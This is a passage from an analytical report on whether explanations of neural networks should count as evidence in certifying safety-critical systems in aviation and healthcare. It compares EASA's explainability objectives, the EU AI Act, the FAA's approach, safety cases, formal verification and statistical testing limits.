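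EXP-06 requires a check that the outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries. This is difficult for a detector because the correct outputs aren't known in flight. The team could look for implausible outputs, such as an object that jumps across the sky between two frames, or compare the detections with radio signals from other aircraft. EXP-07 requires a check that confidence stays at the specified level. If the team sets that level at 80%, the display might mark any detection below it as doubtful.

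EXP-08 and EXP-09 add requirements to record the results of this monitoring and other operational data.

Certifiers can check these monitors more easily than they can check an explanation. For example, they could give a monitor a thousand foggy images from outside the ODD and count how many it flags. However, the monitors mainly warn people when to doubt an output and do not show why the network produced it.

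They would also give little protection against the vapour-trail fault. On a clear day, an aircraft without a trail could approach while every parameter was inside the ODD. The detector would draw no box, so there would be no output to check for plausibility and no confidence figure to compare with the 80% threshold. A comparison with radio signals might catch the miss, but only if the other aircraft was transmitting. Anything that explanation adds to learning assurance would therefore have to come mostly from EXP-01 to EXP-03.

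### From special condition to proposed rules

EASA has applied its explainability objectives in certification since at least 2022. After an applicant proposed to embed a neural network in an aircraft system, the agency issued a special condition, which adds requirements when existing specifications do not cover a novel feature. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in the main chapter of the first concept paper (2021). The stated reason is that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes lack adequate provisions on explainability and on the assessment of ethics. The document does not cite a similar lack for training or testing, so EASA apparently saw explanation as one of the clearest gaps in its rules.

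The UK Civil Aviation Authority has posted a copy of this special condition on its consultation website. The copy's cover page warns that links in the document lead to EU law and directs readers to UK law. The copy does not show that the UK imposes the same condition on its own applicants.

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. The main change would be to turn guidance that EASA has applied project by project into a general framework of detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal addresses unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes and data from outside the intended operational domain. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect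 deviations from them and keep traceable records. Like the concept paper, the proposal would limit criticality at first and rule out learning in service.

EASA told Halldale that operational explainability is key because operators have to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out the aircraft detector, since nobody can usefully follow millions of multiplications. The detector might qualify if a faithful account of the main features behind each detection is enough.

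The proposal is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and on 10 September the news site AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' trade notice *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

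EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post, describes its opening chapters. According to the post, EASA keeps the distinction between development and operational explainability. It also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and treats the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers show that an output arose within conditions the system was built to handle, instead of tracing it to a written rule. This is weaker evidence, because every vapour-trail error could occur within those conditions.

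According to the post, EASA proposes "delegated oversight" for systems that act with no person involved, in which an independent system does the job of a human supervisor. The supervised system would have no user to receive explanations in flight. Almost all the remaining need for explanation would come from engineers, certifiers and investigators, which makes EXP-01 to EXP-03 more important as automation increases. In early December 2026, EASA's consultation page still listed the document as a proposed issue.

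### What the AI Act adds

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act sets requirements that resemble some of EASA's objectives. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its capability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

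Waller's November 2025 presentation for EASA, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links Article 13 to instructions for use with information about risks, and Article 14 to preventing or minimising risks. Both articles mainly concern the people who use and supervise a system. They are good grounds for confidence figures and monitors, but neither requires a developer to show certifiers what a network has learned. To require that, EASA has to rely on its own argument about the limits of learning assurance.

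The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Its examples are applicants for a job or for public benefits, who may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act also provides a right to an explanation. Fairness to the person affected is a good reason for such a right, but it does not show that explanations prevent accidents.

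Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 applies yet. The original date for stand-alone high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure
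- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

Legal 500 adds that these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards become available.

The two articles do not directly bind a company that builds an aircraft detector, so it cannot simply plan for one of these dates. The Act works through aviation's existing approval process. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. This wording leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements to aviation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery towards a similar arrangement. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

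NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step in carrying out Article 108. The regulations involved, listed in EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, include those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes. The substance of Articles 13 and 14 will apply in each of these areas when its own rules change, which could be before or after August 2028.

### No threshold for an adequate explanation

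A developer cannot tell in advance from EXP-03 how good explanations have to be. EASA sets no threshold, and it calls the methods it lists "illustrative", partly because they apply mainly to image-processing networks. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA asks for a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context", which is reasonable but hard to measure. The developer also describes the need for explanation under EXP-02 before choosing a method to meet it, so describing a modest need makes EXP-03 easier to satisfy.

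Suppose one team files saliency maps for 20 correct detections with a note that the highlighted areas look like aircraft. Another team examines thousands of detections, checks that hiding the highlighted pixels changes the output, and asks outside engineers to interpret the results. Both teams have identified and documented a method. A certifier would presumably prefer the second team's work, but could not point to a numerical target that the first team had missed.

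EASA would reply that the science is young. It describes explainability as a key area of current research and expects best practices to emerge that will allow it to add objectives or means of compliance. Setting a threshold too early could do harm if developers could meet it with heat maps that merely look convincing. The ISO/IEC specification offers no obvious threshold to borrow either, because it is a guide to approaches for different stakeholders and life-cycle stages.

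Certification also relies on expert judgement elsewhere, for instance when reviewers decide whether an ODD is complete. This only partly supports EASA's position, because those reviewers can compare the ODD with the world and notice that it leaves out snow. EASA depends most on expert judgement when reviewers assess heat maps, and there it is least reliable, because reviewers don't know what the network relied on and so cannot see whether a heat map is faithful.

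EASA's framework includes a fallback, a separate part on safety risk mitigation, for cases in which developers cannot open the "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective. They might then limit the detector's authority or add a conventional warning system beside it. This makes the requirements more workable, but it weakens the claim that explanation is indispensable. If a good safeguard can make up for a poor explanation, then explanation is one of several ways to reduce the risk.

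EASA could make EXP-03 more demanding without prescribing a method. It could ask developers to train several copies of the detector with known faults, such as a reliance on vapour trails, and mix them with sound copies. Engineers would then use the proposed method to try to find the faulty copies without knowing which they were. The developers would report how many faults the engineers found, how many sound copies they wrongly rejected, and whether they did better than colleagues who had only the test results. This would give certifiers figures to judge, though it would not prove that the method could find a fault nobody had thought of.

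## The view that explanation is supporting evidence in a safety case

Jia, McDermid and colleagues, from the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary, give explanation a more modest role than EASA does. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), they use interpretability methods to support particular claims in a safety case, alongside performance tests and other evidence. They conclude that these methods are valuable but cannot assure safety alone.

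Jia and colleagues say safety depends on six aspects of a system: performance, data management, robustness, the user interface, explainability, and other safety controls. An example of such a control is a rule in an online triage service that certain words always trigger an emergency response. On this view, whether a model is opaque or readable does not by itself determine whether it is safe. Jia and colleagues draw the six aspects as the axes of a hexagon and let the enclosed area stand for safety. They call this a heuristic, and it should not be treated as more than that, because a system with perfect scores on five axes and zero for data management would still fill two-thirds of the hexagon.

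Jia and colleagues expect explanation to help most with validation, the check that a system suits its intended use. Nobody has written down how a model should weigh a patient's heart rate against their oxygen level, but clinicians can look at what the model relies on and compare it with medical knowledge. They see no role for interpretability methods in checking that the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results.

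### A model for taking patients off a ventilator

Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need a tube in the windpipe. If staff remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but if they wait too long, the patient suffers needless discomfort and remains at risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement in the case study is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

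McDermid and colleagues compared two networks on the task of predicting readiness within the next hour. The data come from the MIMIC-III database. They trained the networks on 1,839 admissions, tuned them on 229 and tested them on 231. The model in the case study takes 25 features, including vital signs and ventilator settings.

Jia and colleagues first compared six types of model by AUC-ROC. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who is not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, while the two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored 0.827 and 0.808. Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well, but they judged this gap large enough to choose the network and explain it afterwards.

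The comparison is less decisive than it looks. It leaves out generalised additive models (sums of terms that can each be plotted), which the same paper lists as readable. The single decision tree also beat a random forest, which combines many trees and scored 0.748. This is unusual and may mean that the alternatives were tuned less carefully than the network.

**Influence functions.** The team then had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that staff had to reinsert the tube within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have come off the ventilator too soon, so the model could learn the same mistake from them. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They picked a test case on which the networks disagreed. Only the network trained without these patients gave the right answer, which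 was to continue ventilation.

To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. ∇L(z) is its gradient for the training example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the extra emphasis on z would shift the network's parameters, and ∇L(z_test) converts that shift into a change in the test error. With this formula, the team did not have to retrain the network for each example they might remove.

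Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more made the prediction worse than made it better. The team therefore left these patients out. This is weak evidence, because three out of 15 means little unless we know how common failed extubations were in the training data. If they made up a fifth of the examples, about three would be in the list by chance. Counting how often each network was right across all the cases where they disagreed would have been a more direct test.

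**DeepLIFT.** This method scores each feature by comparing the network's activations for a patient with its activations for a reference input. The reference here had the lowest value in the data set for every feature. Averaged over all the data, the most important features were, in order:

1. how sedated or agitated the patient was
2. the share of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator's mode
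4. the peak pressure as the patient breathed in
5. the pressure that the ventilator maintained at the end of each breath

Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The team compared the ranking with a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators, consulted clinicians, and concluded that the network relied on clinically valid factors.

The scores depend on the choice of reference, and a patient with the lowest value of every feature is unlikely to resemble a real one. Averaging can also hide effects. If high age pushed the score up for some patients and down for others, the average could be near zero even though age mattered in both groups. McDermid and colleagues add that a model that does not appear to use gender or ethnicity may still be biased, because ignoring such characteristics rarely removes the risk.

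Jia and colleagues used a program called DiCE to find counterfactuals, which here are small changes to a 78-year-old woman's record that would reverse the model's advice. Her score was 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE produced three altered versions of her record, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Two changed five features and the other changed nine. The team takes the minimum of five as a sign of robustness for this patient, but accepts that one patient's results cannot show that the model is robust in general.

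Even for this patient, five is only the smallest number of changes that DiCE found. All three versions included a successful trial of unassisted breathing, a lower pressure at the end of each breath and a different ventilator mode. Perhaps those three changes, or the breathing trial alone, would have been enough. The team could have checked this by making the changes one at a time.

### The claims in the safety argument

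Jia and colleagues present the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence. The top claim is that the model "meets the timely extubation safety requirement". The table lists the main claims under this top claim, nearly word for word.

| Claim | Evidence | Acknowledged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm selection considers the trade-off between performance and explainability | AUC-ROC of the six models | None |
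| Choice of a trained model respects the safety requirement | Influence functions | The wider claim about model learning needs more evidence, for example on the choice of training parameters |
| Performance demonstrated | AUC-ROC | None |
| The counterfactuals show robustness for a specific instance | DiCE | The wider claim of robustness needs many more patients |
| The feature importance is supported by clinical evidence | DeepLIFT, the checklist and clinicians' opinions | None |
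| Data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in this paper | The whole claim |
| Analytical/technical validation demonstrated | None in this paper | The whole claim |

Two further claims are that DeepLIFT and DiCE were reasonable choices of method. The team had not used the model in operation and warns that its evidence would not justify doing so. Clinical trials will often be necessary as well.

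### What the argument loses without explanations

Without the explanations, this argument would still have the AUC-ROC figures to support its claims about performance and the choice of algorithm. But it would have no evidence that the team chose the right trained model, that the model is robust, or that it relies on valid clinical factors. Together, the last two claims are what Jia and colleagues call clinical validation.

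The loss looks heavy because the diagram is meant to show where explanation can contribute, so explanations support much of it. Other evidence could replace some of these explanations. The team could choose between the two trained networks by testing both on more patients, and could measure robustness by adding realistic errors to thousands of records.

The claim about clinical factors is harder to support by other means. Like the aircraft detector that relies on vapour trails, a network could do well on test admissions from the same database for the wrong reason, by picking up habits peculiar to the staff who treated those patients. A list of the features it relies on might reveal this. A trial in another hospital could too, but later and at some risk to patients. In this case, explanation mainly adds an early warning of errors that the available test data cannot expose.

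The most serious gap in the argument is the lack of an error rate, and explanations cannot fill it. An AUC-ROC of 0.923 means the model would rank about 8% of pairs of ready and unready patients in the wrong order. It does not show how often the model, at its threshold of 0.5, would advise removing a tube too early. McDermid and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show this either, because they mix early and late errors, which harm patients in different ways. The requirement sets no limit for either kind of error. An assessor should want these rates and limits before any feature ranking.

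### When an explanation counts as evidence

A safety case also needs an argument that its explanations are good enough for the purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, provide a template for one. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it:

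- **Right method.** The method gives the type of interpretation that the top claim needs, and it is suitably faithful to the way the model works. If investigators need to know why a system gave one output, an account of the whole model is the wrong type.
- **Right context.** The explanation arrives at the right time, in the right setting and for the right audience. A diagnostic tool may need to explain every prediction to a doctor in the clinic, whereas a self-driving car may need to explain itself only after an incident.
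- **Right format.** The audience can understand the explanation and finds it relevant.

The paper's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can inspect the map next to each diagnosis. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the map is part of the system. That is true of the sequence of steps, but the map doesn't explain how either network works internally. A clinician can see that the map is wrong, but not why the second network drew a particular conclusion from a correct map.

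Checked against the template, the later ventilator case has a weakness. Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT because it handles two known problems of gradient-based methods: abrupt jumps in the gradient, and gradients that fall to zero for features that matter. Those are good reasons, but the team did not measure how faithful DeepLIFT was to this network, so the claim of suitable faithfulness would have only general support. The claim about audience would also limit the use of the averaged ranking. It may help a regulator decide whether to approve the model, but a doctor at the bedside needs the scores for one patient.

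Ward and Habli leave testing the template with practitioners to future work. They also do not say how much faithfulness is enough, so two assessors could fill in the same template and disagree.

### A proposal for the NHS

Two NHS standards require health software to have a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists hazards and the measures taken against them. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Neither specifies what to record about a learned model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five checkpoints. Gigiu is an independent researcher and registered nurse, and the proposal is not NHS policy.

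At the first checkpoint, developers examine what the model relies on overall and record any worrying dependence in the hazard log. At the second, they check whether explanations of individual predictions agree with clinical reasoning. Clinicians then judge whether they can use the explanations, and the findings go into the safety case before release. After release, the developers watch for changes in the explanations, which could mean that the model or the patients it is used on have changed.

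Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers log the hazard that the model could miss patients with unusual symptoms, then retrain the model on additional data. The new SHAP results look better balanced, and the developers add them to the safety case.

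An odd set of weights is a good reason to open a hazard, but a more balanced set is a poor reason to close it, because the example gives no figures on whether the retrained model misses fewer patients with unusual symptoms. Those figures are needed under Gigiu's own principle that explanations are "corroborative rather than conclusive". Elsewhere the paper calls explanation an active safety control, which goes too far, because a SHAP plot may prompt someone to fix a model but does not stop the model from missing a case of sepsis.

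The most useful proposals are that developers report how stable their explanations are from one run to the next, and tie each explanation to the exact versions of the model and data that produced it. Without a record of versions, a safety case could include an explanation of a model that the hospital no longer uses. Nobody had tested the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it. Gigiu suggests piloting it first on lower-risk tools in the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the UK medicines regulator and the NHS test ways to regulate medical AI.

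### SAFEXPLAIN

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN ran from October 2022 to 2025 and applied a similar idea to spacecraft, cars and trains. Its six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, produced a development process and working software. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to conventional safety management that adds steps for AI to the V-shaped life cycle. One partner, the Swedish institute RISE, built *EXPLib*, a software library that links explanation methods to activities in that life cycle.

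The project also built checks that run alongside the model. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the official report on the first 18 months, describes three questions that they answer:

- Is the input unlike the training data, for example a dog in front of a system trained only on people?
- Can the model make a trustworthy prediction for this input, even if the input resembles the training data?
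- Does the input contain enough information, or do objects overlap so much that the model cannot tell them apart?

insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a main demonstration in which the learned component influences decisions but does not make them alone. In the space version, one spacecraft docks with another. A model estimates the target's position and orientation from camera images, while other software checks for drift and sensor faults. The car version supports assisted braking, and the rail version checks for anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics.

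The clearest result comes from a live simulation of the docking approach. *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by AIKO, the Italian company that led the space case, reports that the team added sensor noise, delayed some images and deliberately disturbed the model. The diagnostics detected all of these faults, and a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was feasible. AIKO does not give the number of trials or the rate of false alarms, and the team that built the system also chose the faults.

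This is encouraging evidence for monitoring and backup systems but not much evidence about explanation, because a monitor can detect a late image even if no one knows how the model interprets images.

None of these accounts describes use in an operating spacecraft, car or train. In October 2025, SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released its platform with what it calls "toy" examples from the three industries. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's project plan included an assessment by outside certification experts, but CORDIS lists only early and interim reports as deliverables, and the assessment is not among them.

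### When a plausible explanation misleads

McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system too much if its explanations look more rigorous or complete than they are. They also point out that interpretability methods are descriptive, so a method can show that a model gave a feature a large weight, but not that the weight was justified. Ward and Habli cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's finding that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead. Such explanations may not capture causes, may change greatly when the input changes slightly, and may be only one of several very different explanations that fit the model equally well.

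The ventilator case may contain an example. DeepLIFT ranked the ventilator's mode third, and Jia and colleagues found this reassuring because some modes do not suit a patient who is starting to breathe unaided. But staff choose the mode, and if they switch to a gentler one once they believe a patient is nearly ready, the network could score well by detecting their decision. It would then be least useful when staff had missed the signs of readiness and most needed advice. The ranking fits both interpretations, and a clinician who expects the mode to matter may not think of the second.

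A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model is sound if faulty models often produce one too. For example, if one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the explanation looks sensible for 95% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones, then seeing a sensible explanation would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.6%. With a better method, whose explanations looked sensible for only 10% of faulty models instead of 80%, the chance would fall to 1.2%. An assessor who does not know these rates cannot tell how much confidence the explanation justifies. Tests of faithfulness and blind trials with deliberately faulty models can help to estimate the rates.

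An explanation that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. Even with the weaker method, it raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 31%. A fairly poor method can therefore be used to look for problems, but a safety case needs a good one to support the claim that there are none. For the ventilator model, the ranking of the mode belongs in the hazard log as an open question. The team could retrain the network without the features that staff control and see how far its performance drops.

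## The views that reject after-the-fact explanation

Jia and colleagues accept post hoc explanations as evidence if someone checks them. Other researchers and regulators doubt that such explanations should count for much in approving a high-stakes system, but they disagree about what should replace them. Some would approve an opaque model based on measured performance, formal proof and an architecture that limits the harm when the model is wrong. Others, of whom the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best known, would replace the opaque model with one that people can read.

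### Medicine already uses treatments that nobody could explain

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, recalls that designers once hoped expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier decades, would justify their advice from a model of causes in their field and principles for acting on them. London argues that doctors often cannot do this. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and convincing theories have led them to use treatments that later failed in trials. London would therefore prioritize empirical checks of accuracy and reliability, and would restrict each model to the task for which it has been validated.

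The comparison with aspirin has limits. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while a test set measures only whether a model's predictions match the records. A drug is also the same in every hospital, whereas a model may receive images from a scanner its developers never used. Accepting opaque models on the same terms as opaque drugs would require something like clinical trials, a much more demanding standard than a good test score.

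Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think current explanation methods are unlikely to earn the trust of health workers, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as is commonly hoped, when the decisions concern individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray may mark part of a lung, but it does not show whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to an irrelevant texture. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the network relied on the same signs a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from outside the developer's institution, and caution against making explanation a condition of clinical use.

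They still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model as a whole. Their argument is therefore stronger against explanations for pilots and doctors than against those EASA wants engineers to examine before approval.

Babic and colleagues (2021) also note in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that many of the machine-learning medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved may use black-box models. A general requirement for explanation would therefore in practice require post hoc explanation.

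*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' practical understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. This claim is about how people perform, so experiments can settle it. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds good reason to discourage black boxes that act on their own, but not to discourage all medical AI that lacks explanations.

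### The FAA's application-by-application approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from the US rules for aircraft systems. These rules require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but do not prescribe how it works inside. The FAA expects them to be adequate for models that stop learning before they enter service. It settles the details with each applicant in an issue paper, starting with low-risk functions, and plans to write general guidance once it has enough experience.

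The FAA recognises the same difficulty as EASA. According to the roadmap, conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which does not readily extend to AI. But the FAA lists explainability as a research topic, whereas EASA has set objectives for it. In the nearer term, the roadmap proposes extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some models as black boxes, but gives no date for it.

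Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, explained the reasoning to Adams in the 2024 interview *I'm Here to Learn*. For Pham, the engineering question about a learned component, as about any other, is whether its minimum performance meets expectations. Pham nevertheless called the lack of explainability "a major problem", because developers struggle to give even a functional description of what they have built. The FAA's first step is to get that description by analysing the data. Under the roadmap, pilots should also have a solid understanding of how automation operates and malfunctions, which they can have without knowing a network's weights.

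**The cruise-level adviser.** Bezzecchi and colleagues list the evidence for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. None of it shows why the network recommends one altitude over another, and the published accounts mention no requirement to explain its outputs. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel, reported by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, that the company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year, although the function was not new and the purpose was to test the route to certification.

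Both accounts rely on Collins employees, and neither reproduces the issue paper, which could contain conditions they leave out. The issue paper also records an agreed way to show compliance, not the approval of a product. The case therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the FAA will accept a low-risk network without an explanation of its outputs.

For harder cases, the FAA is exploring safety arguments built on three "overarching properties". Intent means the developers have correctly defined what the system should do, correctness means the system does it, and innocuity means anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the approach to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The aircraft detector that relies on vapour trails would fail on innocuity.

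### How many hours of testing are enough?

Even perfectly representative tests can support only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs a test so long that a system with a failure rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This means that e^(−pT) must be no more than 0.05, so

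T ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

The table applies this to the usual targets for large airliners. The last column assumes 100 aircraft that fly day and night.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
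| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

These figures are for a test with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/p to 4.7/p. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because they tested a different model.

Simulation can produce flight hours much faster than real flying. At the panel that Evans reports, Jon Damush, the head of the avionics company uAvionix, urged regulators to accept more evidence from simulation. But the value of a billion simulated hours in haze depends on how accurately the haze is simulated, which is hard to measure without a lot of real flying.

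Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that testing could not demonstrate such low failure rates for conventional software either. Aviation therefore also relies on reviews, traceable requirements and structural coverage, which work badly for neural networks. Testing alone could therefore be enough for the cruise-level adviser, and perhaps for a function whose failure would be major. For anything more critical, supporters of the performance-first view need another kind of evidence, or a system that depends less on the network.

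**Protective architecture** can lower the reliability required of the network itself. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a separate conventional system misses only one in 10,000 of the network's errors. The network could then be allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of testing would be enough. But this calculation requires the two systems to fail independently. If fog makes both fail, we can't multiply their failure rates, and the real risk could be thousands of times higher.

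JG Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the same panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Layers of hardware and software around them are meant to detect a fault, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. The FAA roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. One answer is that a backup can be safe but impractical for routine flying, for example because it turns away from every distant speck.

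### Proof, and a list of known mistakes

A formal proof avoids the problem of sampling because it covers every input in a defined region. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, we know without testing any values that the output can't exceed 2. A verification program calculates such limits through the whole network. The limits become looser with each layer, and when they are too loose to show whether the required property holds, the program can split the problem into cases in which particular neurons are on or off. It ends with a proof, an input that violates the property, or no answer in the time allowed.

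Cofer (2023) describes a network that Boeing developed to avoid collisions. A verifier called Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and is less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. The engineers found this fault without explaining the network's reasoning, which is good evidence for the performance-first view. However, they first had to think of the property and state it in terms of distances and directions.

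Network size is the main limit on verification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) note that the computation Reluplex needs to verify a network grows exponentially with the network's size. Faster methods exist, but the paper cites a comparison in which no tool could both handle large networks and always reach an answer.

The DLR paper goes further with a safety net, which stores every mistake a network is known to make. The method suits ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems whose designers have already calculated the best advice for each situation. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. A heavily reduced table for the drone version still exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory. The developers build a safety net in three steps:

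1. They train a small network to reproduce the table.
2. They run the network on every entry and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong.
3. In flight, the system looks for the current situation among the stored mistakes. If it is there, the system uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons each and matched at least 97% of the table entries. With the stored corrections, they matched all of them. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

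The guarantee holds only at the grid points in the table. A real intruder will usually be between them, where the network could still give different advice. An earlier version of the method covered the space between the points by formally verifying 304,000 boxes, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds. The full tables for ACAS X are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the new study.

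"100% correct" here means that the system agrees with the table, so it reproduces any error in the table. More importantly, the method needs a table that gives the right answer for every input. Safety nets look like a very good solution where engineers already have such a table and use the network to save memory. They can't be used for the aircraft detector, because nobody can list all possible photographs of the sky.

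### A certificate based on random samples

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a method for systems that have no such table. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights.

RoMA takes one image, creates many slightly altered versions and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version. If those scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA averages this estimate over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper limit. The system passes if that limit is no higher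 than δ.

This makes the regulator decide publicly how much risk is acceptable, and it gives outsiders a test they can repeat. There is also some evidence that the estimates are accurate. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with automatic emergency braking and a target of one failure in a billion hours. They report no measured results for it, and the target looks out of reach. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

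n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years. An accuracy of 1% doesn't help at this scale either. The normal curve could give a tiny figure from far fewer samples, but only by assuming that its shape holds far beyond the range the samples can check. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures, and that an unsafe system can be certified as a result.

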